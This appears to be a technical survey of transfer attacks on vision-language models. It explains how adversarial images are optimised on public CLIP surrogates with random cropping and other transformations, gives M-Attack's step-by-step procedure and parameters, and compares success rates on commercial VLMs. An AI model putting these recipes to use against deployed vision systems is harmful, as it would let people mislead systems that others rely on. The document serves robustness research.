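# Random cropping and other input transformations in transferable attacks on vision-language models

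## How an adversarial image carries over from one model to another

An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while a person notices little or nothing. Researchers described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and it also occurs in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) altered a photograph of a military tank so that Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a small open VLM, called it an ambulance.

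Someone attacking a commercial VLM usually does not have access to its image encoder, so they compute the altered image on other, freely available models, called surrogate models. The VLM that receives the image, and whose internals the attacker never sees, is the victim model. Transfer is the success of an image made with surrogate models against a victim model that was not used to make it. Many of the strongest transfer attacks crop or otherwise transform the image at random at every step, which makes the result transfer better but also makes each step noisier.

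### Inside a vision-language model

A common VLM design has three parts. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write this as y = L(M(f(I)), T), where I is the image, T is the text prompt, and f, M and L are the encoder, projector and language model. The image reaches L only through f, so anyone who controls the output of f has considerable control over the answer. In the four open VLMs that Zini and colleagues attacked, f held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters.

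LLaVA is an open VLM from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its successor LLaVA-1.5 takes images 336 pixels on a side, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), and its encoder cuts each image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder produces 1,024 numbers for each patch, and the projector turns these into 5,120, the length of the list that represents a word in the language model (*X-LLaVA* (2024) gives both figures). The language model then processes the 576 patch lists and the words of the question as one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats LLaVA as the minimal template for the whole design, with a frozen encoder, meaning that training the VLM does not change the encoder's published weights. It is not public how closely commercial VLMs follow this template.

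LLaVA's encoder is a version of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole image or the whole text. Within each batch of 32,768 pairs, training moved the embeddings of each true pair closer together and those of the roughly one billion mismatched combinations apart. Pictures and sentences about the same thing therefore end up near each other in a shared space. The image encoder received random square crops of the training pictures, so it also had to match captions to parts of a scene. OpenAI published the weights of several sizes. In a name such as ViT-B/32, "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "B" for the base size, and 32 is the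 width of a patch in pixels.

An attacker can use a public encoder as a surrogate for the victim model's unseen one. The two may be the same encoder, as with LLaVA. If they differ, the attacker hopes that encoders with similar training tasks represent pictures in similar ways, so that a change which moves one encoder's embedding towards "ambulance" moves the other's the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, the change must first carry over from the surrogate encoder to the victim's encoder, and then through the projector and language model into the text.

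An adversarial image built on one model does not reliably carry over to another. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built images on one public encoder at a time and scored how well the effect carried over to the embeddings of other encoders. Images built on CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 0.55 on CLIP ViT-B/16, but only 0.09 on the large version of DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

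The second condition looks doubtful even when the encoders match. Zhang and colleagues compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14 with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, which contains an encoder of that type. The number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one set was 0.112, and two random sets of the same size would give about 0.11. The parts of an image that matter most to the encoder are therefore a poor predictor of the parts that matter most when the VLM writes its answer.

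### What the attacker wants and what the attacker may do

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong description, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular one, usually the content of a second picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker changes one picture, called the source image, so that the victim reports the content of the other, called the target image.

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. Zini and colleagues tried both on the same four VLMs, using 50 steps for each and pairing source and target images at random. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model, while targeted success ranged from about 2% to 47%. The researchers optimised the attacks on each victim's own encoder, so these figures don't measure transfer, but they isolate the effect of the goal. Because of this difference, untargeted success rates,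 such as the 80% that Zhang and colleagues report for their attack on GPT-4o, are not comparable with targeted ones.

An attacker who can't see inside the victim model can use a query-based attack, which involves sending the model many slightly different versions of the image and estimating from the replies which changes bring the answer closer to the target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used 100 queries for each estimate and updated the image in eight steps. *Chain of Attack* (2024) criticizes such methods as slow and arguably not "black-box", since they extract information from the victim. A pure transfer attack sends the victim nothing until the image is finished.

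### The objective and a single step

Write x for the source image, δ for the change to it, and f for the surrogate encoder. The targeted transfer attack then looks for the δ that solves

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The limit ε is commonly 16 on the 0–255 scale that image files use. Some attacks aim at a sentence instead of an image. For example, *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces f(x_target) with the embedding of a target text.

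Because the surrogate's weights are public, the attacker can compute the gradient g, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the similarity would change if that value rose. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, g has 150,528 entries. The simplest attack uses only their signs:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε)

Here α is the step size, and clip replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. For example, let ε = 16 and α = 1, and consider a pixel whose red value was originally 120 and has been raised to 135 by earlier steps, so δ is 15. If g is positive at this entry, δ becomes 16 and the red value becomes 136. If g is positive again at the next step, the sum is 17, clip returns it to 16, and the red value stays at 136. If g is negative instead, δ drops to 15. The red value always stays between 104 and 136.

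Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.00001 moves its pixel as far as an entry of 10. How far a pixel moves over the whole attack therefore depends on how consistently the sign repeats. A pixel whose gradient has the same sign at every step reaches its limit after 16 of the usual 300 steps, while one whose sign alternates stays near its original value.

This procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses it with ε = 16, 300 steps and, for most victims, α = 1. Kwak and colleagues use the same settings on a scale from 0 to 1, where ε is 16/255 and α is 1/255. The choice of optimiser seems to matter little for a victim that is easy to attack. When Li and colleagues tried two other optimisers, one with momentum and one that rescales each entry of the gradient,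 their success rate on GPT-4o stayed between 93% and 95%.

### Three things called a budget

Papers on these attacks use "budget" for three different quantities, and a method can save on one while spending more of another.

The perturbation budget ε usually limits the change to each pixel separately, so an attack cannot use unused budget in the sky to change a dog in the foreground by more than ε. Kwak and colleagues conclude that an attack can reach this limit in a region that has little influence on the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead treat ε as an average over the image, and their formula lets pixels in important regions exceed it.

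The step budget is the number of updates, commonly 300. Li and colleagues call it the "computational budget", which is easy to confuse with the amount of compute an attack uses, measured in passes through surrogate encoders. Attacks with the same step budget can use different amounts of compute if one does more in each step. Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so if a forward pass is one unit, a plain step through one encoder takes three. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops in every step and compares each crop with P extra target images, which takes K(3 + P) units. With their usual K = 10 and P = 2, each step takes 50 units.

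They also report that M-Attack-V2 does better with 100 steps than M-Attack, the method of Li and colleagues, does with 500. But counted in passes, M-Attack-V2 uses 5,000 units per encoder and M-Attack uses 1,500. Running time need not grow in proportion, because a graphics card can process several crops at once. Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured 24 seconds per image for M-Attack-V2, using two crops per step instead of ten, and 22 seconds for M-Attack.

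### How papers count a success

Because a VLM answers in free text, the attack success rate (ASR) is computed using a second language model, the judge, which decides whether the answer matches the target. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the victim model describes both the altered image and the target image, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The ASR is the share of images that score above 0.3. This threshold is lenient, because the judge's instructions are to ignore fine detail and to reserve scores between 0.3 and 0.5 for texts that share a general theme but describe different things. Kwak and colleagues require a score above 0.5 and use a different judge, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

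The keyword matching rate (KMR) is meant to depend less on the judge's discretion. Li and colleagues labelled each target image by hand with several keywords, for example "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had a language model check which of them a description contains, synonyms included. They count successes at three thresholds, which require a description to match at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords. With the three keywords above, "A child at a table" matches one and passes only the first threshold, while "A child with a cake" matches two and also passes the second.

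For M-Attack on GPT-4o, the three rates were 82%, 54% and 13%, while the ASR was 95%. A high ASR therefore means that the victim model usually names something close to the target's subject, but much less often describes the whole scene. An attack can also meet the lowest threshold even when it rarely succeeds, presumably because everyday words turn up in unrelated descriptions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues (2026), an attack with an ASR of 1% on GPT-6 Astra still matched a quarter of the keywords in 14% of cases.

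### The whole-image attack and overfitting

AttackVLM, from Zhao and colleagues (2023), is the simplest version of the targeted attack, and most later methods start from it. At every step, it compares the entire source image with the entire target, without any random transformation. Zhao and colleagues paired each of their source photographs from ImageNet with a random caption, then used an image generator to make a target image from the caption. With ε = 8 and 100 steps, they compared pulling the source towards the embedding of the caption with pulling it towards the embedding of the generated image.

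On the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32, the similarity between the altered image and the target sentence reached 0.570 with the sentence objective and 0.302 with the image objective. The painted target images themselves scored only 0.313. It should raise suspicion that images altered with the sentence objective scored far higher than actual pictures of the sentence's content. On the victim models, the image objective did better. The table gives the similarity between the victim's answer and the target sentence, averaged over several text encoders.

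| Victim | Unaltered image | Sentence objective | Image objective | Image objective, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 | 0.542 |

Zhao and colleagues (2023) interpret the reversal as overfitting. Ordinarily, a model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data and then fails on new data. Here the image corresponds to the model, and the surrogate to the training data. The optimiser raises the similarity in any way the surrogate's weights allow, and many of those ways are specific to that encoder. The table also shows little transfer to some victims. On LLaVA and Img2Prompt, even the better objective barely changed the answer until the attackers began to send queries.

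AttackVLM fails almost completely on commercial VLMs. Li and colleagues measured an ASR of at most 2% on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, and Zhao and colleagues (2026) found between 0% and 5% on six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Raising ε did not help on GPT-4o, where the rate was 2% at ε = 4, 1% at 8 and 2% at 16. The changes also rarely confused GPT-4o, which gave vague answers, with words like "blurry" or "abstract", for only 6% of the failed images, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.0.

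AttackVLM uses a single surrogate, which could account for some of this. But Li and colleagues also compared ways of matching source and target within their own method, and whole-image matching produced the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest ASR on the victims. Randomly cropping the source lowered the similarity somewhat but transferred far better. Past some point, then, higher similarity on the surrogate is no longer evidence that an attack will transfer better.

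## Transforming the image during the attack: resizing, shifting, scaling and mixing

Data augmentation is the usual remedy for overfitting in training. Each training picture is cropped, shifted or recoloured at random, so the model cannot rely on details peculiar to one version. Attackers use the same remedy to keep the altered image from overfitting to the surrogate model. At every step they transform the image, for instance by resizing it, and compute the surrogate's gradient for the transformed copy.

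### The expected loss and how to estimate it

Let t be a random transformation from some distribution T, such as a shift of up to ten pixels in any direction. The attack now looks for the δ that solves

maximise E[ cos( f(t(x + δ)), f(x_target) ) ], with the same limit ε on δ.

E is the average over the transformations in T, weighted by their probability. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, using the classifier's loss instead of the cosine.

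Suppose δ alternates between +16 and −16 along each row of pixels. A surrogate may respond strongly to this pattern, but shifting it by one pixel flips every sign, and shrinking the image to half its width averages neighbouring values to zero. The pattern therefore has little effect on the expected loss, while a change that stays the same over a wider area survives both transformations. This matters for transfer because models can divide an image along different grid lines, as CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 do, so a pattern that works only when aligned with one grid is unlikely to work on the other.

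The exact average is usually too expensive to compute, so the attack estimates its gradient from N random transformations t₁ to t_N:

g ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ cos( f(tᵢ(x + δ)), f(x_target) )

With N = 1, a step takes no more computation than in the plain attack, and its direction is right on average but varies with the random draw. A larger N makes the direction vary less, but each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, and halving the spread takes four times as many copies. With N = 20, an attack of 300 steps computes 6,000 gradients per surrogate instead of 300. The transformation must also be differentiable, so that the gradient can pass back through it to the original pixels. Resizing is differentiable because each pixel of the resized image is a weighted average of original pixels.

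### From printed objects to random resizing

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the principle expectation over transformation. They had full access to the classifier they attacked, Inception-v3, and wanted pictures and objects that would fool it from many angles and in different light, not attacks that would transfer to other models. For flat images they randomised size, rotation, brightness, position and noise. They tested 1,000 images under 1,000 new random transformations each, and the classifier output the attacker's target class 96.4% of the time on average. For solid objects, they averaged the loss over 40 rendered views at each step and reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next because rendering was slow. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

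Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. Their method allowed larger changes because it penalised visible differences instead of setting a fixed ε. An attack with ε fixed at 16 cannot exceed that limit, so widening the range must eventually make it less effective.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used random transformations to improve transfer. At each step, their attack transforms the image with probability one half and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The transformation resizes the image to a random width between 299 and 329 pixels, then pads it to 330 with zeros placed randomly around it. The attack uses only one copy of the image per step, so this adds almost no computation.

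The experiments also show the overfitting that the method is meant to reduce. All the attacks were untargeted and used Inception-v3 as the surrogate. An attack with one large step fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6% of images and another classifier, Inception-v4, on 23.5%. Using many small steps instead raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 99.9% but lowered it on Inception-v4 to 14.8%. Adding random resizing and padding to the many-step attack raised the Inception-v4 rate to 35.5% and left the Inception-v3 rate at 99.9%.

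Momentum, which adds the gradients of earlier steps to the current one, raised transfer to 36.6% without any transformation and to 63.9% with random resizing. The joint gain of 49 points exceeds the sum of the two separate gains, about 43. A plausible reason is that momentum has some of the same effect as a larger N. Xie and colleagues set it so that earlier gradients never fade from the sum, so each step draws on all the random sizes and positions used so far.

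### Shifts, brightness, mixing and frequencies

Classifiers trained or built to resist adversarial images tend to base their answers on different regions of the picture than ordinary classifiers do. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, therefore wanted a perturbation that depends less on exact position. Their objective is a weighted average of the loss over every shift of the image by up to k pixels in each direction, which requires (2k + 1)² copies, or 441 for k = 10.

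They avoided this cost with an approximation. If a small shift hardly alters the gradient, then the gradient g of the unshifted image can stand in for all the others, and the average becomes

Σ w(i, j) · (g shifted by −i, −j) = W ∗ g.

Here W is the grid of weights w, and ∗ is convolution, which replaces each entry of g with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This smooths the gradient, so the attack tends to change adjacent pixels in the same direction. The method is deterministic and needs only one gradient per step. Dong and colleagues justified the approximation for convolutional networks, which respond in much the same way wherever an object lies. It may hold less well for a vision transformer, where even a small shift moves pixels from one patch to another.

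Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, averaged gradients over five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. "Scale" in their title refers to brightness, not image size. The copies are fixed rather than random, and each step requires computing five gradients. They reasoned that applying a transformation t before a classifier f creates a new classifier, f(t(x)), provided that t leaves the loss nearly unchanged. They called this model augmentation, since it turns one surrogate into several without any training. They found that multiplying pixel values by anything from 0.1 to 1.3 barely changed the loss of four classifiers, but the darkest of the five copies, at one sixteenth, lies outside that range.

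At each step, *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) picks three random images from other categories, adds each one to the source image at a fifth of its strength, and computes gradients at the same five brightness levels, for 15 gradients per step. The source image has to dominate the mix. When the researchers tried mixup, a training technique that blends two images and their labels on equal terms, the success rate on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, and transfer to Inception-v4 barely rose, from 43.6% to 44.2%.

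Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, argued that different classifiers mostly rely on the same regions of a picture, where the main object is, but differ in how much they rely on each frequency, from broad shapes to fine texture. Their spectrum simulation attack first adds random noise to the image. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to express the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, multiplies the strength of each pattern by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, and converts the result back into pixels. Each step of the attack averages the gradients from 20 copies of the image randomly altered in this way.

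### Do the newer transformations beat the older ones?

Between 2018 and 2022, the number of gradients per step rose from 1 to 20, which makes it hard to tell how much each new transformation contributed. Wang and colleagues compared several methods using the same images, ε = 16, ten steps and momentum, but the methods used very different amounts of compute. The table gives each method's untargeted success rates for images built on Inception-v3. The last column is for a version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial images to resist them.

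| Transformation | Gradients per step | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.6% | 13.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1 | 64.3% | 19.9% |
| Smoothing (shifts) | 1 | 48.8% | 24.8% |
| Brightness copies | 5 | 69.4% | 32.5% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 39.0% |
| Brightness and resizing | 5 | 85.0% | 48.0% |
| Brightness, resizing and smoothing | 5 | 83.6% | 65.2% |
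| Admix, resizing and smoothing | 15 | 89.0% | 72.2% |

When each method is used alone, the newer ones do better, except for smoothing on Inception-v4, but newer methods also use more gradients. Wang and colleagues did not run random resizing with 15 copies per step, so we can't tell from the table how much of Admix's lead comes from mixing and how much from averaging.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of transformation matters. When Wang and colleagues pasted in a patch of a second image instead of faintly adding the whole image, and kept the rest of the procedure the same, transfer was much lower. On adversarially trained models, pasting patches did worse even than using the five brightness copies alone. Wang and colleagues also found that transfer to ordinary classifiers tended to fall with more than three added images. When Long and colleagues applied their random noise and multiplication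 to pixels instead of frequencies, average success with Inception-v3 as the surrogate was 15 points lower. Their spectrum attack with momentum reached 88.2% on Inception-v4, compared with 75.0% for a rival method that also samples 20 examples per step.

The spectrum attack's lead over Admix is less consistent. Long and colleagues combined each method with resizing and smoothing, then averaged the results over nine defended classifiers. The spectrum attack led by 74.7% to 66.1% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but Admix led by 79.0% to 78.2% with Inception-ResNet-v2.

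### Several transformations in one step

The last three rows of the table are augmentation ensembles, attacks that combine several kinds of transformation. One combines brightness changes, resizing and smoothing. At each step, this attack makes five copies of the image at different brightness levels, may resize and pad them at random, averages their gradients, and smooths the average.

This combination of three older methods uses five gradients per step, while plain Admix, which is newer, uses fifteen. The combination still beats Admix on both victim models, narrowly on Inception-v4 and by 26 points on the adversarially trained model.

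The best combination of methods depends on the victim model. When Wang and colleagues added smoothing to brightness and resizing, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 83.6% on Inception-v4 but rose from 48.0% to 65.2% on the adversarially trained model. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can't tell whether adding smoothing will help or hurt.

Adding transformations also brings diminishing returns. With four surrogates, the spectrum attack with resizing and smoothing succeeded on an average of 92.2% of images across the nine defended classifiers. When Long and colleagues added the brightness copies, the average rose to 95.4%. If the attack runs each of the 20 spectrum copies at all five brightness levels, it must compute 100 gradients per surrogate at each step for that gain of about three points.

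### Image-text models: rescaled sets and shuffled blocks

All these results concern untargeted attacks on classifiers. Researchers next applied the idea to CLIP and the related models ALBEF and TCL, which all match images with captions. ALBEF and TCL process image and text separately at first and then jointly. An attack on these models usually replaces one word of the caption and changes the image within ε = 2, an eighth of the limit common in attacks on VLMs. It succeeds if the matching image or caption no longer ranks first in a search.

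The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA, 2023) replaces the image with a small set of rescaled, slightly noisy copies, usually four, and pushes the whole set away from the captions. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, Liu, Zhou and He (2025) compared SGA with older attacks and with their own Local Shuffle and Sample-based Attack (LSSA). The table gives the attacks' success rates when the task is to find an image's caption, with ALBEF as the surrogate model.

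| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| One word only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| Image and word (Co-Attack) | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 44.7% | 33.3% |
| LSSA | 97.3% | 59.4% | 36.3% |

On TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training tasks, SGA succeeds nearly three times as often as Co-Attack. The results on CLIP are much less impressive. Replacing one word without changing the image already succeeds 29.3% of the time on CLIP, so most of SGA's and LSSA's success there may come from the text.

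LSSA divides the image into four quarters, picks one at random, cuts it into four smaller blocks and shuffles those. It averages the gradients of 20 such copies per step. Liu and colleagues also tried shuffling blocks across the entire image. Adding this global shuffle to SGA raised success on TCL from 44.7% to 48.3% but lowered it on ALBEF itself from 97.2% to 92.0%. The local shuffle reached 56.2% on TCL and 96.5% on ALBEF. They argue that these models depend on where things are in a picture, so a useful transformation varies the image without destroying its layout. The shuffle contributes less within the complete LSSA, where removing it lowered success by 4.7 points on TCL and by only about one point on each of two CLIP models.

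Liu and colleagues then gave the results to four open VLMs and asked whether the picture showed what the text described. The attacks' success rates barely differed. On MiniGPT-4, Co-Attack succeeded on 25.8% of pairs, SGA on 25.5% and LSSA on 27.6%, and on the other three VLMs LSSA beat SGA by about one percentage point. The large gains from transformations in caption search did not carry over to models that answer in text, at least with an ε this small.

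### A second look in 2026

*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) re-examines SGA and two more elaborate successors, DRA and SA-AET. All three attacks replace a word in the caption, alter the image, then return to the original caption and choose a replacement word again. Removing the third stage from SGA left the image and caption embeddings slightly closer together on the surrogate, ALBEF, but raised the success rate on CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7%. The third stage overfits the attack to the surrogate, a problem that also affects AttackVLM.

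Their own attack, SimVLA, drops the third stage. It chooses the word to replace by comparing the caption with the image, whereas earlier attacks used only the caption. It also removes the word least related to the image from the caption before altering the image. On CLIP, SimVLA succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 37.8% for SA-AET, and took 2,873 seconds for the whole test set instead of 8,040. Most of the gain came from the new way of choosing the word, since success fell to 41.6% with the old one.

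SimVLA represents the image in that comparison by the average embedding of four noisy copies. Ren and colleagues replaced the noise with rescaling, rotation and cropping in turn, and the success rate on CLIP stayed between 49.2% and 52.5%. This test varied only the copies that help to select a word, not those used to compute the gradient that changes the image, so it does not show that all transformations work equally well in an attack.

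Their results on nine VLMs, again with ALBEF as the surrogate, fit less well with the idea that more diversity means better transfer. DRA and SA-AET diversify the images in more complicated ways than SGA, and both beat it in caption search on the three other models, but SGA beat both on all nine VLMs. On GPT-5.5, the success rates were 41.0% for SGA, 19.6% for DRA, 19.2% for SA-AET and 45.2% for SimVLA. An attack counted as successful if the VLM answered that the image and caption did not match. Since the attack had also replaced a word in the caption, some of those answers may have been correct, and the rates cannot be compared with those of attacks that change only the image.

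### Random transformations in attacks on commercial VLMs

An early attack on a commercial VLM had a far lower success rate than the 95.4% on defended classifiers. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023) tested SSA-CWA, which combines spectrum copies with several surrogate models, on Bard, a chatbot that Google has since replaced. Bard described 22% of the images wrongly, even though the attack was untargeted, so any wrong description counted as a success.

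*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes random transformations and the use of several surrogates as standard strategies. M-Attack, for example, randomly crops and resizes the source image at every step. The paper's own method, O-Attack, keeps both strategies and also randomises the surrogate through dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal values. Because the average similarity can be high even when the attack fails on some transformed copies, O-Attack's objective maximises the average and also penalises variance across copies and surrogates.

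## Random cropping and resizing at every step

M-Attack replaces AttackVLM's whole-image comparison with a comparison of random crops. Li and colleagues, who presented it at NeurIPS 2025, acknowledge that earlier attacks had already matched a source image to a target. They claim that their analysis of why such matching works or fails is new. They began with images that had failed to deceive commercial VLMs.

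### What the failed images had in common

In the failed images, the pixel changes looked much like uniform random noise, with no recognisable trace of the target. Depending on the attack and the victim model, between 6% and 76% of these images got a vague description. In other cases, the changes did not affect the model's answer.

Li and colleagues blame an over-reliance on global similarity. The whole picture's embedding can move towards the target's without any part of the picture resembling the target. They conclude that an attack should put recognisable details of the target into local regions.

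"Uniform" must refer to how the changes are arranged across the picture, not simply to their sizes. Changes spread evenly between −16 and 16 would have an average size of 8 and a root mean square, which gives large changes more weight, of 9.2. Measurements by Zhao and colleagues (2026) convert to 7.7 and 9.2 for M-Attack, and to about 9 and 10 for AttackVLM, the attack it improves on. By these two measures, M-Attack's changes are at least as close to uniform as AttackVLM's.

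### One step of M-Attack

Each of the 300 steps goes as follows:

1. Pick a random rectangle that covers between 50% and 100% of the source image, including the changes made so far, and cut it out.
2. Resize this crop to the surrogate's input size, for example 224 by 224 pixels.
3. Compute the embedding of the crop and the embedding of the target image, which can be whole or randomly cropped too.
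4. Compute the gradient of their cosine similarity with respect to the original pixels, averaged over the surrogates.
5. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the total change to ±ε.

Suppose the crop is a square that covers 64% of a 224-pixel image. Its sides are 0.8 times as long as the image's, or about 179 pixels, so step 2 enlarges it by a factor of 1.25. Pixels outside the crop don't affect the similarity, so their gradient is zero and they don't change until a later crop includes them. The victim receives the full image at the end.

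M-Attack uses one crop per step, so it needs no more passes through the surrogates than a whole-image attack with the same encoders. The random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues shares this property, but it keeps the whole picture and varies its width by only about 10%, while M-Attack crops away up to half of the picture and can magnify the rest by a factor of 1.4.

### Overlap and new area

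Li and colleagues state two conditions for the crops. If A and B are the areas of the source image that the attack sees at two different steps, then

A ∩ B ≠ ∅, and |A ∪ B| > |A| and |A ∪ B| > |B|.

The first condition requires the crops to overlap. Both steps update the pixels in the shared area, so the changes there have to suit more than one view, which keeps the steps consistent with each other. The second condition provides diversity by requiring each crop to contain some area that the other lacks. Without it, every step could use the same region, and if that region were the whole picture, M-Attack would revert to whole-image matching.

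The lower limit of 50% ensures that any two crops overlap, because two regions that each cover more than half of a picture can't be disjoint. If the crops were randomly placed squares that each covered only a tenth of the picture, about half of all pairs would not overlap.

Any two square crops that each cover 64% of the image share at least 56% of their area, and 84% on average. Each new crop therefore gives the surrogate mostly pixels from the previous crop, plus one or two strips of new ones. When crop size varies, random sampling does not always meet the second condition, because a crop of the full picture contains every other crop.

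Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from two crops are almost unrelated even when the crops have much in common. This makes M-Attack's steps noisy.

### Why higher similarity went with less transfer

In Li and colleagues' comparison, whole-image matching reached the highest similarity on the surrogates but, surprisingly, had the lowest success rate on the victims. The high similarity is expected, because an attack that optimizes one view of the picture for all 300 steps should score higher on that view than an attack that uses a different view at each step.

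One explanation is the patch grid of vision transformers. During a whole-image attack on CLIP ViT-B/16, every pixel stays at the same place in the same patch at every step, so the optimiser can build patterns that depend on this alignment. When the attack enlarges a random crop covering 64% of the image's area, each patch is only 12.8 original pixels wide instead of 16, and the patch borders move at each step. The gradient for a pattern that helps in only one alignment then keeps changing sign, so the pattern does not build up.

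Cropping also makes the task harder in a useful way, because M-Attack requires each crop to match the target, whereas a whole-image attack requires only the full picture to match. The optimiser therefore has to place traces of the target in many regions and at several sizes. This is close to what Li and colleagues mean by local detail, although they did not separate this effect from that of the grid.

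### Which transformations can replace the crop

Li and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, and found that cropping the source image was essential, while also cropping the target made little difference. Cropping the source changes which pixels each step updates and how they fall into patches, while cropping the target changes only the embedding that the attack aims at. Zhao and colleagues (2026) later argued that cropping the target does some harm, because it moves the goal at every step.

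Random rotation and translation of the source also worked, but colour jitter, which randomly changes properties such as brightness and saturation, did not. These results fit the two conditions. Rotating or shifting a picture moves some of it out of the frame but keeps most of it in view, so consecutive views overlap without being identical. With colour jitter, the surrogate receives the same area every time, and each pixel stays in the same patch.

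Colour changes can still help when added to spatial transformations. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, made five copies of the altered image at each step. They multiplied the copies' pixel values by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and scaled each copy's red, green and blue values by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Averaging the gradients of these copies raised the mean ASR on six commercial VLMs from 67.5% to 85.5%.

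Colour accounts for only part of this 18-point difference, because the attack with colour changes used five copies per step and the comparison attack used one. Admix, an older transformation, reached 81.8% with five copies, so the brightness and colour changes gained less than four points over it. These results come from 100 image pairs per victim.

### The results of 2025

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 pairs of source and target images with ε = 16. The ASR was 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5, for which they used a smaller step size of 0.75. They also report more than 90% on GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o1. Part of this success is due to M-Attack's surrogate ensemble of three CLIP encoders, since the gain from using cropping and the ensemble together was larger than the sum of their separate gains.

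GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 differ less in keyword matches than in ASR. On Gemini 2.0, 75% of the descriptions matched at least one of the three keywords, 53% at least two and 11% all three, compared with 82%, 54% and 13% on GPT-4o and 31%, 18% and 3% on Claude 3.5. These figures are for older models, and the order of OpenAI and Anthropic has since reversed. Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR for M-Attack of 40% on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

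In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of M-Attack and AttackVLM, using 1,000 image pairs. The rates were somewhat lower for the 2025 models, and the comparison was much less favorable. The table gives the share of images that scored above 0.3, the threshold Li and colleagues used.

| Attack | Surrogate | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
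|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (whole image) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.8% | 23.5% | 2.4% |
| AttackVLM (whole image) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 20.1% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| AttackVLM (whole image) | CLIP ViT-g/14 | 69.9% | 55.8% | 3.5% |
| M-Attack (random crops) | All three | 86.8% | 75.5% | 17.9% |

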